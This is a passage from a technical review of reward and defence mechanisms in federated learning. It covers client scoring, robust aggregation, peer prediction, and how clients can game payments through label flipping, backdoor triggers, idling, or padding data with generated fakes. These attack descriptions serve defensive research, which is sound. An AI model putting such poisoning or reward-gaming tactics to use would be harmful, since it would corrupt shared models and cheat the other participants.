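Xu and colleagues also tried five existing methods for detecting hostile clients. The best one caught the attacker in about 3% of rounds, even though the server was told how many attackers there were. Random guessing would have caught it in 10%. Four of the methods look for updates that differ too much from the rest, and the fifth looks for clients that are suspiciously alike. An estimate of the shared model's next step fits neither pattern because it resembles what an average honest client would send.

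### When clients score each other

In peer-to-peer training, clients exchange models directly with a few neighbours and no server combines them, so the clients calculate the scores themselves. In TRIP-Shapley, the method of Anada and colleagues, each client tests its neighbours' models on a shared test set in every round and sends the scores to a coordinator. The coordinator combines the scores without receiving any models, and credits each client for its work as that work spreads through its neighbours to others.

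A client could report a false score for itself or a partner. It could also send its neighbours a worsened version of the model it had before training, so that its training appears to have improved the model more.

The method defends against each. The coordinator compares what different neighbours report about the same client and replaces outliers with its own estimate. If a client receives a starting model less accurate than its own, it keeps its own.

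Anada and colleagues tested these defences on photo data with 25 clients, and measured the ratio of the lying clients' total score to the total they would have received if honest.

| Method | Largest inflation, similar data | Largest inflation, different data |
|---|---|---|
| No defences | 4.0 (8.1 for DICE, an earlier method) | up to 158.9 |
| With defences | below 2.2 | much lower |

So when clients had similar data, liars could still roughly double their scores in the worst case. When clients lied separately, the coordinator flagged every false report and no honest ones. When groups of three, five or seven clients colluded, it still caught all of them but also replaced the reports of six or seven honest clients per round. With seven liars among the 25 clients, that is more than a third of the honest ones. Anada and colleagues did not measure how much this changed honest clients' final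 scores.

The defences assume that most of each client's neighbours are honest, that the coordinator is honest, and that nobody opens duplicate accounts. The tests also did not include liars who adapt to the defences, for example by keeping their exaggerations small enough to pass.

### What the test set decides

Even if every client is honest, a score measures how useful a client's data is for predicting the records in the test set. Suppose the three hospitals are scored on test records from patients like hospital B's, who stay 4 days on average. The finished model predicts 5.6 days. With full retraining, the leave-one-out scores are about 2.7 for B, −0.8 for A and −1.6 for C. Hospital C has the lowest score even though its 600 records are correct, because its patients differ from those in the test set. The choice of test set therefore determines which patients a client's data must help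 predict to earn a reward.

Rare cases are a harder version of the same problem. Suppose nine clinics hold the same common records, and a tenth is the only one with records of a rare disease, which accounts for 1% of the test set. Any one of the nine can raise the model's accuracy by 90 percentage points, and the tenth can add 1 point. Under the Shapley value, the nine split their 90 points and get 10 each. The tenth gets 1, although the federation could lose any one of the other nine with no drop in accuracy.

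Leave-one-out reverses the ranking, giving the tenth clinic 1 point and the others 0. Neither set of scores is a sensible basis for payment. A server that paid by leave-one-out would pay nothing for the common records, even though the model needs them.

If the test set has no cases of the disease, the tenth clinic scores zero under both methods. If it has only a few, the score depends on those few. Anada and colleagues used 500 test records, so a disease found in 1% of them would have five cases, and one lucky or unlucky prediction would change the clinic's score by a fifth. The server could weight each disease equally, or score clients class by class as the Maverick-aware method does, but it would still need enough correctly labelled cases to test on. The rarer the disease, the less likely the server is to have enough cases, and that shortage is presumably the reason for including the clinic.

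Choosing the measure matters as much as choosing the records. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, scored the same clients in four ways:

- Performance is the model's accuracy on the test set.
- Fairness is how similar the model's rate of positive predictions is for two groups, such as men and women.
- Reliability is the share of predictions that stay the same when random noise is added to the inputs.
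- Resilience is the share of correct predictions that survive small changes designed to cause mistakes.

He trained models on income records, photos and film reviews, with 4 or 20 clients, and calculated GTG-Shapley and leave-one-out scores for each measure, except fairness on the film reviews, which had no groups to compare. On photos, the shared model grew more accurate during training while its reliability and resilience fell from around 0.9 to between 0.05 and 0.3. Rewarding accuracy alone would have paid clients even as the model became easier to fool.

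With 20 clients, the GTG-Shapley scores for accuracy had almost no relation to those for the other three measures, with every rank correlation between −0.08 and 0.08. With four clients, the relation was sometimes stronger. On photos with different data at each client, the correlation with accuracy was −0.32 for reliability and −0.39 for resilience, so clients that helped accuracy more tended to help reliability and resilience less. On film reviews, both correlations were positive.

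Pejo concludes that no single measure is enough for rewarding clients. The results for 20 clients are weaker evidence for this than they look. With that many clients, each client's score is very small and varies a lot, and such noisy scores would be uncorrelated even if the true contributions were related. The negative correlations on photos are stronger evidence, though they come from only four clients.

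A consortium that cares about several measures could give each a weight and add up the weighted scores. With exact Shapley values, this gives the same result as scoring clients once on the weighted total, because Shapley values are linear. The members would have to agree on the weights first, and each would have a reason to argue for weights that favour its own data.

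## Experiments on reward mechanisms with poisoned and low-quality clients

Researchers usually test a reward mechanism by simulating a federation in which some clients behave badly, then measuring the final model's accuracy and sometimes the clients' earnings. These experiments are good evidence of whether a server can keep bad updates out of the model. They are much weaker evidence that rewards improve behaviour, because the bad clients usually act the same way whatever the server pays them.

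### The standard design

Experiments start with a public set of labelled images. The most common, MNIST, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing, and CIFAR-10 has small colour images of ten kinds of object. The researchers divide the training images among simulated clients, often unevenly to imitate non-IID data. A popular method draws each client's mix of labels from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. A large α gives all clients similar mixes. When α is 0.5, a common choice, many clients hold mostly a few classes.

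The researchers then make a fixed share of the clients bad. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a comparison of attacks and defences, include these simple attacks:

- Label flipping: the client trains normally but on wrong labels, for example with every 3 marked as a 4.
- Sign flipping: the client trains properly, then reverses its update so that it pushes the model away from the right answers.
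- Random updates: the client sends random numbers.

Label flipping can represent either a saboteur or a hospital with careless annotators, since the server receives the same update from both.

Finally, the researchers compare the model's accuracy on the test images with its accuracy under plain federated averaging and under one or more defences. Zhang and colleagues complain that people who propose defences tend to test them against only a few attacks, in setups that differ between papers. They ran 15 attacks against 17 defences, none of which involves payments. They used two datasets, two training methods and two levels of difference between clients, for a total of 2,040 settings.

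### Robust aggregation

Robust aggregation replaces the ordinary average with a rule that limits the influence of extreme updates. For a trimmed mean, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter, discards a fixed share at the top and bottom, and averages the rest. For Krum, the server allows for f bad clients out of n, adds up each update's squared distances from its n − f − 2 nearest updates, and uses only the update with the lowest total.

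Suppose five clients send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and −9 to a model with one parameter. The plain average is −0.86, so one bad client reverses the direction of training. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values gives 1.1. Krum with f = 1 also gives 1.1, the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to its two nearest neighbours (0.02).

Krum's guarantee for f bad clients out of n requires 2f + 2 < n, so it covers at most 48 bad clients out of 100. It also assumes that honest clients have similar data. Some attacks get around such rules. In a mimic attack, the bad clients all copy one honest client's update, which gives that client's data too much influence. The copies are hard to filter out because they are identical to a legitimate update.

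Robust rules also work better against some attacks than others. *Secure and Private Federated Learning* (2025) compared plain averaging with several versions of Krum on SENTIMENT140, a collection of tweets. The Krum versions were more accurate when attackers sent extreme updates or added noise, but all the methods failed under label flipping. This is probably because a client with flipped labels still trains normally, so its update may not look extreme.

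### Filtering an update and paying less for it

Filtering a client's updates changes the model, while adjusting its payment changes only what the client earns. Suppose a hospital labels its scans carelessly. If the server discards the hospital's updates but pays it the usual fee, the model is safe, but the hospital has no reason to fix its labels and the federation loses its data. If the server cuts the fee but averages the updates in, the hospital has a reason to improve, but the model is worse until it does. A saboteur with outside funding may ignore the fee, in which case only the filter can stop it.

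A server can filter out harmful updates without rewarding clients. In FLTrust, one of the defences that Zhang and colleagues describe, the server trains its own update on a small clean dataset and weights each client's update by how closely its direction matches. An update that points the opposite way gets no weight. FLTrust is a natural baseline for a reward mechanism that scores clients on clean data, because it shows how much the server can achieve with that data without rewards.

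### A Bayesian mechanism with half the clients hostile

In *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning*, Commey, Sarpong and colleagues (2025) use one test to decide both which clients to pay and which models to include. In each round, the server tests every client's model on 200 clean examples. If the model's loss, a measure of its error, is below 2.5, the server pays the client 10 and includes the model in the average. Otherwise it pays nothing and discards the model. Training costs the client 2, so an accepted client makes 8 and a rejected one loses 2.

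The average gives every accepted model the same weight, so a client gains nothing by exaggerating its number of records. The mechanism is called Bayesian because the server knows what share of clients is malicious but not which ones. But the payment rule doesn't use that share.

Commey and colleagues prove two properties:

- Individual rationality: an honest client expects to make 10 times its chance of passing, minus 2. It therefore profits from joining if it passes more than 20% of the time.
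- Incentive compatibility: if a poisoned model almost never passes, the client that sends it loses about 2 and would have done better to stay out.

The experiment tested the mechanism with 100 clients, 40 rounds and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Bad clients replaced every label with the next class, so a 3 became a 4 and a 9 became a 0. The table shows the final accuracy.

| Data | Share of bad clients | Plain averaging | Krum | Bayesian mechanism |
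|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30% | 95.3% | 85.3% | 97.0% |
| MNIST | 40% | 87.1% | 87.2% | 97.0% |
| MNIST | 50% | 43.5% | 81.6% | 96.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30% | 80.7% | 73.7% | 81.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 40% | 78.6% | 69.0% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50% | 35.4% | 0.33% | 80.7% |

With half the clients flipping labels on MNIST, the mechanism was 53 points more accurate than plain averaging and 15 points more accurate than Krum. It doesn't need an honest majority, because the server tests each client's model on the server's own clean data instead of comparing it with the other clients' models. Honest clients earned between 7.56 and 7.79 per round on average, which implies that they failed the test in only one or two of the 40 rounds.

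### What the accuracy figures measure

Paying 0 or 1,000 instead of 10 would not have changed any accuracy figure, because the payments are not used to compute the model and the experiment fixes which clients poison their data in all 40 rounds. If the server rejected these clients every time, each lost 80 in total, which by the theorem no rational client would do. The experiment therefore tests the filter, but not whether the payment would persuade anyone to stop poisoning their data.

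The theory and the experiment also involve different kinds of attacker. In the theory, a malicious client's utility is its payment minus its cost, like an honest client's, so it gains nothing from damaging the model. In the experiment, the attackers behave as if their only goal were to damage the model.

Commey and colleagues mention FLTrust, the most relevant comparison for the filter, but didn't test it. They say their method, unlike FLTrust, doesn't rely on a trusted data source, but the server's 200 clean examples are such a source.

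Commey and colleagues also give little information about what attackers earned. They state that the server consistently rejected the attackers' models and paid them nothing, but their tables list earnings only for honest clients. The total revenue column lists about 31,200 for MNIST with half the clients bad, which is the average honest client's profit multiplied by 100 clients and 40 rounds, even though only 50 clients were honest. Those 50 could have received at most 20,000 in payments.

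Krum's 0.33% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST almost certainly means that the model learned the flipped labels and names the next class for nearly every picture. Commey and colleagues call the result near-random and blame the weakness of distance-based rules on harder tasks, but random guessing among ten classes is right about 10% of the time. The attackers all changed their labels in the same way, so their updates may have resembled each other more than the honest clients' updates did, in which case Krum would select an attacker's update. With 50 bad clients out of 100, the test is also just outside the range that Krum's guarantee covers.

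Krum's results depend on which single client's update the server uses, so one run is a weak basis for comparison. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) repeated its runs with four clients. Against attacks meant to make the model worse overall, Krum's average error was 23.8, with a standard deviation of 10. Krum did much better against a backdoor, which makes the model fail only when the input contains a certain trigger. The backdoor worked 94.9% of the time under plain averaging, 49.8% under a trimmed mean and 6.4% under Krum. Commey and colleagues' tables give one accuracy for each setting and no spread between runs.

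### The client that does no training

The threshold of 2.5 allows a client to earn the reward without training the model. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, the average over the examples of −ln of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. An untrained network with ten classes gives each class a probability of roughly 10%, so its loss is about ln 10 ≈ 2.30, which passes. In the first round, a client can return the model unchanged and collect the reward of 10. In later rounds the shared model is better, so an unchanged copy is even more likely to pass.

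Idle clients also make more profit than honest ones, at 10 per round compared with at most 8. Over 40 rounds on MNIST, that comes to 400 instead of about 312. If all 100 clients idled, the server would pay out 40,000 for an untrained model. This is a Nash equilibrium, because a client that started training would see its profit per round fall from 10 to 8. The proof of incentive compatibility doesn't exclude this outcome because it covers only honest and poisoned updates.

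The threshold is also lenient towards bad labels. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 8%, which is worse than guessing. If a client flips 80% of its labels and its model learns to reproduce that mixture, the model gives the correct label a probability of about 20%, for a loss of 1.6, and passes. Real networks don't reproduce the mixture exactly, so some of these models might fail. Still, the rule pays the same 10 for a wide range of data quality.

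| What the client does | Cost | Payment | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on correct labels | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Trains with 80% of labels flipped | 2 | 10, if the model learns the mixture | 8 |
| Trains with every label flipped | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Returns the model unchanged | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stays out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The experiment covers only clients that flip every label and clients that flip none. A malicious client that knew the threshold would flip as many labels as it could and still pass, doing damage while earning as much as an honest client.

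A stricter threshold wouldn't solve the idling problem because, as with the pass marks in contract menus, an idle client can return the shared model once it is accurate enough to pass. The server could pay only for models that beat the one it sent out, but an honest client with unusual data may make the shared model worse on the test set, and clients can also inflate improvement scores. The lenient threshold may be meant to protect honest clients whose data covers only a few classes.

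Carelessness is missing from the experiment too. Honest and poisoned training both cost 2, so a client saves nothing by using bad labels.

### Three other tests

Three other mechanisms from 2025 are SBRO-FL (Fei, Rodríguez-Barroso et al., *Addressing Data Quality Decompensation in Federated Learning via Dynamic Client Selection*), CoSIFL (Xie, Zhang and Yin, *CoSIFL*) and MURIM, a reliability scheme (Madabushi et al.). Their experiments use different data and attacks, but in all three the researchers decide in advance which clients are bad and how they behave.

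| Mechanism | Data and clients | Bad clients | What clients can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBRO-FL | Four image collections, split at random among 40 clients | 32 of 40, with 60% to 90% of labels flipped | Nothing |
| MURIM | Digits, clothing and income records, with 10 to 500 clients | 5% to 30% misreport their resources or break privacy rules, with separate tests of reversed and noisy updates | Nothing |
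| CoSIFL | Clothing and colour photos, with 10 or 50 clients | 10%, 40% or 80%, with flipped labels, reversed updates and two subtler attacks | How much data to train on |

In SBRO-FL, each client names a price, and a server with a limited budget chooses a group it can afford, favoring clients with good reputations. It pays each chosen client its price. After each round, the server calculates these clients' Shapley values on a test set. A client with a positive value gains reputation, and gains more if its price was low. A client with a zero or negative value loses reputation, and loses more with each repeat.

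The formula that turns reputation into a selection score appears to lack a minus sign. As printed, it gives clients far below the average reputation higher scores than clients just below it. The results suggest that the code is correct. Reputation-based selection reached an average accuracy of 76.3% over the four datasets, compared with 69.2% when the server chose clients at random and 65.4% when it used all of them. A server given the identities of the eight clients with clean labels reached 78.2%.

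Fei and colleagues also tested whether low prices would lead the server to choose bad data. Clients with 90% of their labels flipped asked for 6 and clean clients asked for 14, so the budget of 45 could buy seven of the worst clients or three clean ones. The mechanism's accuracy hardly changed, at 76.2%, while random selection fell to 65.3%. This is good evidence that the server can learn to avoid cheap, mislabelled data, at least when honest clients all have similar data. With non-IID data, an honest client with rare records might also lose reputation, which this experiment doesn't test.

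The clients in Fei and colleagues' experiments never react to the mechanism. A client with mislabelled data that stops getting work doesn't fix its labels, lower its price or rejoin under a new name to reset its reputation. Paying each client the price it asks also gives clients a reason to overbid, and Fei and colleagues acknowledge that they assume honest bids. They report accuracy but not how much of the budget went to clients with mislabelled data, so it isn't clear how much the server spent on learning which clients to avoid.

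An idle client that returns the shared model unchanged might also do well under SBRO-FL. Most of the clients chosen at the start have bad labels, and adding the unchanged model to an average of three models trained on bad labels would probably improve the result. The idle client would then get a positive Shapley value and a better reputation without training.

Madabushi and colleagues compared what reliable and unreliable clients earned under MURIM and other schemes. On income records, MURIM gave reliable clients more and unreliable clients less than any other scheme they tested. Reliable clients earned more than unreliable ones under every scheme, but the gap was widest under MURIM. The server also kept finding most liars as their numbers grew. With 30 liars among 100 clients holding different mixes of clothing pictures, it missed two liars on average and excluded no honest clients.

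The accuracy figures are less informative, because clients that misstate their computing power don't necessarily have bad data. In the clothing test, the model was 48.8% accurate with 5% liars and 51.5% accurate with 30%, so the share of liars had no visible effect.

The differences were also small in the attack tests. When attackers reversed and enlarged their updates, MURIM lost 0.87 points of accuracy and plain averaging lost 1.29. When attackers added noise, the losses were 0.02 and 0.28. Plain averaging has no defence, so its small losses show that these attacks left little for any defence to prevent. The paper reports robustness improvements of up to 85%, which matches the comparison with the weakest method in the reversal test, a version of federated averaging with added privacy noise that lost 5.92 points. Krum is listed as a baseline but is missing from these results.

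MURIM may also reward clients that skip training. It pays more to clients that respond quickly, and it checks a client's speed against the computing power the client reports. A client could skip training, claim to have a fast computer, and send back the shared model's previous change, which is likely to point in the right direction. Madabushi and colleagues didn't test this, and they say formal guarantees of incentive compatibility remain to be developed.

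### CoSIFL: a choice of quantity

CoSIFL is the only one of the three in which clients respond to the reward. Each client tests the shared model on some of its own data and raises an alarm if the model does clearly worse than the client's previous one. The server compares the clients that raised alarms with those that didn't to decide which updates to discard. It then divides a fixed sum among the clients in proportion to the product of three numbers: how closely the client's data matches the federation's, how accurate its alarms are, and how many records it trains on in each step.

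Suppose the server offers 90 to two clients that each pay 1 per record. Client A's quality factors multiply to 1, and client B's to 0.5. If B trains on 20 records, they count as 10, and A's best choice is also 20 records. A then receives two thirds of the 90, or 60, and keeps 40 after costs. B receives 30 and keeps 10. B can't do better by training on more or fewer records, so the two choices form a Nash equilibrium.

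This reward depends on the number of records a client says it used, which the server can't observe. If A claimed 20 records and trained on none, it would keep all 60. In the game, a client that contributes nothing earns nothing, so the analysis covers clients that leave the federation but not those that pretend to train.

Xie and colleagues report that CoSIFL was more accurate than Krum, FLTrust and three other methods in every setting they tested. The closest was Siren+, which also uses alarms but has no rewards. They attribute CoSIFL's advantage over Siren+ to the incentives, which is possible, since honest clients in CoSIFL choose how much data to use. Comparing CoSIFL with a flat-payment version would have tested this more directly.

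The settings also make the results hard to interpret, because the clients' data was similar with 10% attackers but differed more with 40% and 80%, so one can't separate the effect of more attackers from the effect of more varied data. The convergence proof assumes that fewer than half the clients are malicious, so it doesn't apply to the 80% case, where CoSIFL's lead over Krum was greatest. The attackers also don't adapt their behavior, even though the server can ban them and stop their rewards.

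Xie and colleagues report that the server's cost falls from 35,000 with 10 clients to 3,509 with 100, and present this as a benefit of having more clients to choose from. But the cost multiplied by the number of clients is about 350,000 at every size they tested, so the figures seem to be averages per client, and the total hardly changes. The figures also don't show how much of the money went to attackers.

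### Letting clients choose

Some studies model clients that respond to the payment rule. In Maleki and colleagues' experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, clients adjust the quantity of their data but can't mislabel it or return an unchanged model. The convergence analysis also assumes that everyone trains on at least one record. *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (2025) lets clients choose their effort after the server announces its rewards, and argues that free-riding isn't an equilibrium in this game because the server pays by a scoring rule instead of by the shared model's accuracy. At least one experiment with competing clients also lets them choose their best response.

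A proper test of incentives would let every client choose the most profitable action, given the other clients' choices. The options should include careful work, cheaper work with worse labels, partial poisoning, participating without doing any work, and staying out. Careful work has to cost the client more than careless work, or the test leaves out the main reason for bad data. Clients would keep choosing until none could earn more by switching. The researchers would then report how many clients still worked carefully, what each action earned, and how accurate the model was.

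They would also need to separate the payment from the filter by running the same clients under three arrangements:

- The server filters updates but pays every client the same fee.
- The server pays by quality but averages in every update.
- The server does both.

If accuracy is the same with a flat fee as with quality payments, the payments add nothing beyond what the filter achieves. Some clients should attack regardless of what they earn, since a real federation may contain saboteurs that the filter has to handle.

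A simulation like this would take little compute on MNIST. With Commey and colleagues' reward of 10, cost of 2 and threshold of 2.5, every client that cares about money would probably end up sending back the model it received unchanged.

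## Scoring clients against each other when there is no test set

A server without clean test data can still compare its clients' submissions with each other. If honest clients learn from similar patients, their submissions should resemble each other more than they would by chance, and submissions from a client that invented its data should resemble the others less. Peer prediction pays each client based on how its report relates to other clients' reports, so the server doesn't need to know the right answer.

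### Forecasting another client's report

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). The simplest way to pay two people for answers nobody can check is to reward them for matching, but this fails when one answer is much more common than the other.

Suppose two hospitals, A and B, label the same scans. A tumour appears in 10% of the scans, and each hospital is right 80% of the time. When A sees a tumour, there is still a 62% chance that B will report a clear scan, because clear scans are so common. If the server paid for matches, A would earn the most by calling every scan clear.

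Peer prediction instead treats A's report as a forecast of B's. The server calculates that B will report a tumour 38% of the time if A really sees one, and 22% of the time if A sees a clear scan. It pays A according to how accurate the forecast implied by A's report is, for example 1 minus the squared error. If A sees a tumour, it expects 0.763 for reporting it and 0.735 for hiding it.

To set these payments, the server has to know that 10% of scans show tumours and that each hospital is right 80% of the time. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Waggoner and Chen (2013) prove in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* that no mechanism can always make honesty strictly better than lying unless the designer knows how the participants' information is related, or knows that this information takes a restricted form.

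Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. If both hospitals call every scan clear without looking, neither gains by changing, and each gets 0.953 per scan, compared with an average of 0.813 for honest work. Waggoner and Chen show that every mechanism with a finite list of possible reports has an equilibrium in which the reports contain no information. They mention two common remedies, which are to make the honest equilibrium the obvious one for participants to expect and to check a small share of the answers. Adding trusted participants who always report honestly combines the two.

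### Paying for shared information

A whole dataset is harder to forecast than a single label. In 2020, Chen, Shen and Zheng, in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, proposed paying each client for the mutual information between its dataset and everyone else's, which measures how much one tells the buyer about the other. The buyer starts with a list of possible states of the world and a probability for each. It works out how the client's data would change these probabilities, does the same for the other clients' pooled data, and calculates

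score = ln [ sum over states of p(state given the client's data) × p(state given the others' data) / p(state) ].

The expected score is the mutual information. A client can't add information about data it has never seen by altering its own dataset, so if the others are honest, doing so can't raise its expected score.

Suppose a treatment has a 50% chance of working, and one client's records raise that chance to 80%. The other clients' pooled data will point one way or the other with 90% confidence, and will be right 90% of the time. Given its own records, the client sees a 74% chance that the others' data will favour the treatment.

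| What the client submits | Chance that the treatment works, judging by the submission | Score if the others' data favour the treatment | Score if they don't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its real records | 80% | 0.39 | −0.65 | 0.120 |
| Every record three times | 98.5% | 0.57 | −1.49 | 0.037 |
| Nothing | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented records that point the other way | 20% | −0.65 | 0.39 | −0.382 |

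Copying records makes a client's evidence look stronger than it is, so the client gains a little if the others agree and loses a lot if they don't. This is an advantage over the Shapley value, which can reward copies.

The buyer can't pay negative amounts, so it rescales the scores. With a budget of B and n clients,

payment = (B / n) × (score − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score).

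In the example, the possible scores run from about −1.61 to 0.59. The honest client expects 79% of the maximum payment, and a client that submits nothing gets 73%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that someone with no real data can profit by submitting fake data, and can profit more by using several fake accounts. They trace the problem to the requirement that payments never be negative. Their guarantee assumes that the buyer can verify identities.

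The method also requires the datasets to be independent once the state of the world is known, so two hospitals that share patients would break this condition. The buyer must be able to calculate what any dataset implies about the state, which requires an agreed prior and statistical model. The scores must also have bounds that the buyer can calculate. This is possible when the list of states is finite but can be difficult for continuous quantities, even within the exponential family, a large class that includes the normal distribution. If clients supply new data every day, the buyer can avoid the need for bounds by paying a day late and scoring each client's data against the other clients' data from that day and the next.

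Even then, honesty is only guaranteed to be at least as good as lying. With finitely many possible states, lies that would change the buyer's conclusions reduce the client's payment, provided the other clients supply enough data. For the average of a normal distribution with known variance, Chen and colleagues say the payment may detect only copied or withheld records. This appears to be wrong, because the score also falls as the client's average moves away from the others'. They also leave open whether more informative datasets always earn more.

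### Why ordinary comparisons reward padding

A buyer without a statistical model could instead use a standard two-sample test to compare each client's data with the rest, and pay less the more they differ. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that payments based on such tests can reward clients for adding fake records.

A small honest sample is often unrepresentative, and its owner may know it. Suppose a hospital has given a new drug to two patients and both recovered. Before seeing any data, everyone expected a recovery rate near 50%, with as much confidence as if they had already seen two recoveries and two failures. The hospital's best estimate of the true rate is therefore four out of six, or 67%. If the buyer penalises the squared gap between the hospital's submitted recovery rate and the rate in a large pool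 of other hospitals' records, honestly submitting 100% has an expected penalty of 0.143. Inventing one failure lowers the submitted rate to 67% and the expected penalty to 0.032.

Clinton and colleagues remove this temptation by having the buyer make the estimate. Given two recoveries, the buyer estimates 67%, so the penalty for reporting honestly is 0.032. If the hospital adds a fake failure, the buyer's estimate drops to 57% and the penalty rises to 0.041.

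Their full mechanism works for any kind of record that can be expressed as a number. For each client, the buyer takes these steps:

1. Pool the other clients' records and set one aside at random.
2. Calculate the share of the remaining pool that is no larger than the record set aside.
3. Calculate the best estimate of that share from the client's submission, the record set aside and the prior.
4. Charge the client a loss equal to the squared difference between the two, which always lies between 0 and 1.

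The name comes from the Cramér–von Mises test, which plots the share of each sample at or below every value and adds up the squared gaps between the two curves. For images or text, the buyer uses a neural network to turn each record into several hundred numbers, repeats the calculation for each number, and averages the losses.

If the other clients are honest, a client minimises its expected loss by being honest too. An honest client with more data also has a lower expected loss, as long as an extra record would still teach the buyer something. The differences are small, though. With continuous data and 10,000 records from other clients, a client with 100 records has an expected loss of at most 0.0017, and one with 1,000 has at most 0.0002.

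Clinton and colleagues suggest paying each client an equal share of the budget multiplied by 1 minus its loss. If a share is 10,000, a client that increases its dataset from 100 to 1,000 records earns at most about 17 more. A client that submits nothing still gets at least 9,160, because guessing that half the pool lies below a random record gives an average squared error of only about one twelfth. When data costs money to collect, they scale the penalty so that the last record the buyer wants earns exactly its cost. This works only if the buyer values the data enough to fund such payments.

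### Doing without a prior

Few buyers could state a prior for photos or sentences, so Clinton and colleagues offer a simpler version. The buyer sets aside one of the other clients' records as before and splits the rest into two groups. It adds the first group to the client's submission and compares the combined set with the second. Suppose the client submits 1,000 records, and the buyer adds 4,000 from other clients and compares all 5,000 with another 5,000. Clinton and colleagues prove that lying can then reduce the client's expected loss by at most 0.0001.

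This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. An honest client's expected loss is already at most 0.0001, and losses can't be negative, so no lie could lower it by more than that. The guarantee doesn't show that lying would raise a client's expected loss.

The experiments give better evidence that it does. In one, a client doubled its data from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, by having a small language model, Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, write new questions in the style of the real ones. In another, the client doubled its flower photos from the Flowers-102 dataset with pictures from an image generator. The table shows the average loss under the prior-free mechanism and three ordinary tests. The scales differ between rows, so only figures within a row are comparable.

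| Measure | 2,500 real questions | The same, plus fakes | About 1,000 real photos | The same, plus fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-free mechanism | 0.00003 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.0032 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (largest gap between the curves) | 0.0127 | 0.0309 | 0.0290 | 0.0738 |
| Cramér–von Mises test | 0.1609 | 3.2760 | 0.1458 | 4.5478 |
| Difference in averages | 0.0015 | 0.0069 | 0.0157 | 0.0896 |

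All four methods gave the padded datasets a higher loss, so these experiments don't show that the new mechanism is better than ordinary tests. The evidence that it is better comes from simulations with simple numbers. With yes-or-no data like the drug example, each of the three ordinary tests rewarded at least one of two ways of padding, while the version of the new mechanism with a prior punished both. With normally distributed data, only the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rewarded the fakes, which the client had inserted between its real values.

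The generators were also small, and a better one would presumably produce fakes that are harder to detect. Even when the mechanism detects the fakes, the suggested payment rule barely penalizes the client, because the fake questions raised the loss by about 0.0005, which would cost a client about 5 out of 10,000.

This mechanism requires access to the records that clients submit. That suits a data marketplace but conflicts with the basic premise of federated learning, that clients keep their data local. Even in what Clinton and colleagues call their federated application, clients hand over their datasets. Each client then receives a random selection of the others' data for its own model, and the selection is larger if the client's loss is lower. Suppose a client's own data is worth 10 to it and everyone else's is worth 20. The rule gives an honest client a selection worth 15 on average, so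 joining is worthwhile.

In this example, however, the rule would make a client whose loss is more than four times the honest average due a selection with negative value. Losses vary by chance, so with a single measurement per record this would happen to roughly one honest client in twenty. The buyer could give such clients nothing, but the proof of honesty doesn't cover that change.

### One record as a check

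A simpler comparison can be enough when the buyer knows a lot about the data. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy designed a marketplace for estimating an average, in which records follow a normal distribution with a known variance and a broker knows what each contributor pays to collect a record. The broker has the cheapest contributor collect every record except one, and the second-cheapest collect the last. Both lose money in proportion to the squared gap between their averages, so each does best to collect and report honestly if the other does.

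They prove that no useful mechanism can go further and make honesty each contributor's best strategy regardless of what the others do. If nobody else collects data, a contributor can invent all of its data without penalty, because the broker has nothing to compare it with.

The broker sets the penalty so that one more record lowers its expected value by exactly the cost of collecting that record. If the cheapest contributor collects 100 records at a cost of 1 each and the variance is 1, the broker multiplies the squared gap by 10,000. Fixed payments cancel the penalty on average, but the second contributor has only one record, so the gap comes mostly from noise in that record. The standard deviation of the first contributor's payment is about 14,300, for data that cost 100 to collect. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy allow negative payments and point out that sharing the work more evenly reduces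 this variation when several contributors have the same low cost.

### Agreement minus chance

Witt and colleagues' mechanism, Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement (KFCA), doesn't need clients' records or a prior. In one version, all clients use their models to label the same public inputs, and nobody needs to know the correct labels. In the other, the server treats each model parameter as a separate question and looks only at the sign of each client's update to it. This version requires access to individual updates, so ordinary secure aggregation would prevent it.

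The server pairs a client with a random peer. It pays 1 if they give the same answer to the same question, and subtracts 1 if the client's answer to one question matches the peer's answer to a different one. On average,

reward = chance of matching on the same question − chance of matching on different questions.

Suppose two labels are equally common and two clients are each right 90% of the time. If both are honest, they match 82% of the time, either because both are right (81%) or because both are wrong (1%). Their answers to different questions match half the time, so the reward is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32.

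| What the two clients do | Same question | Different questions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| One reverses all its labels | 0.18 | 0.50 | −0.32 |
| Both reverse all their labels | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| One always gives the same answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both always give the same answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Subtracting chance agreement also fixes the problem with the tumour scans. Two hospitals that call every scan clear now earn nothing, while honest ones earn about 0.065 per scan.

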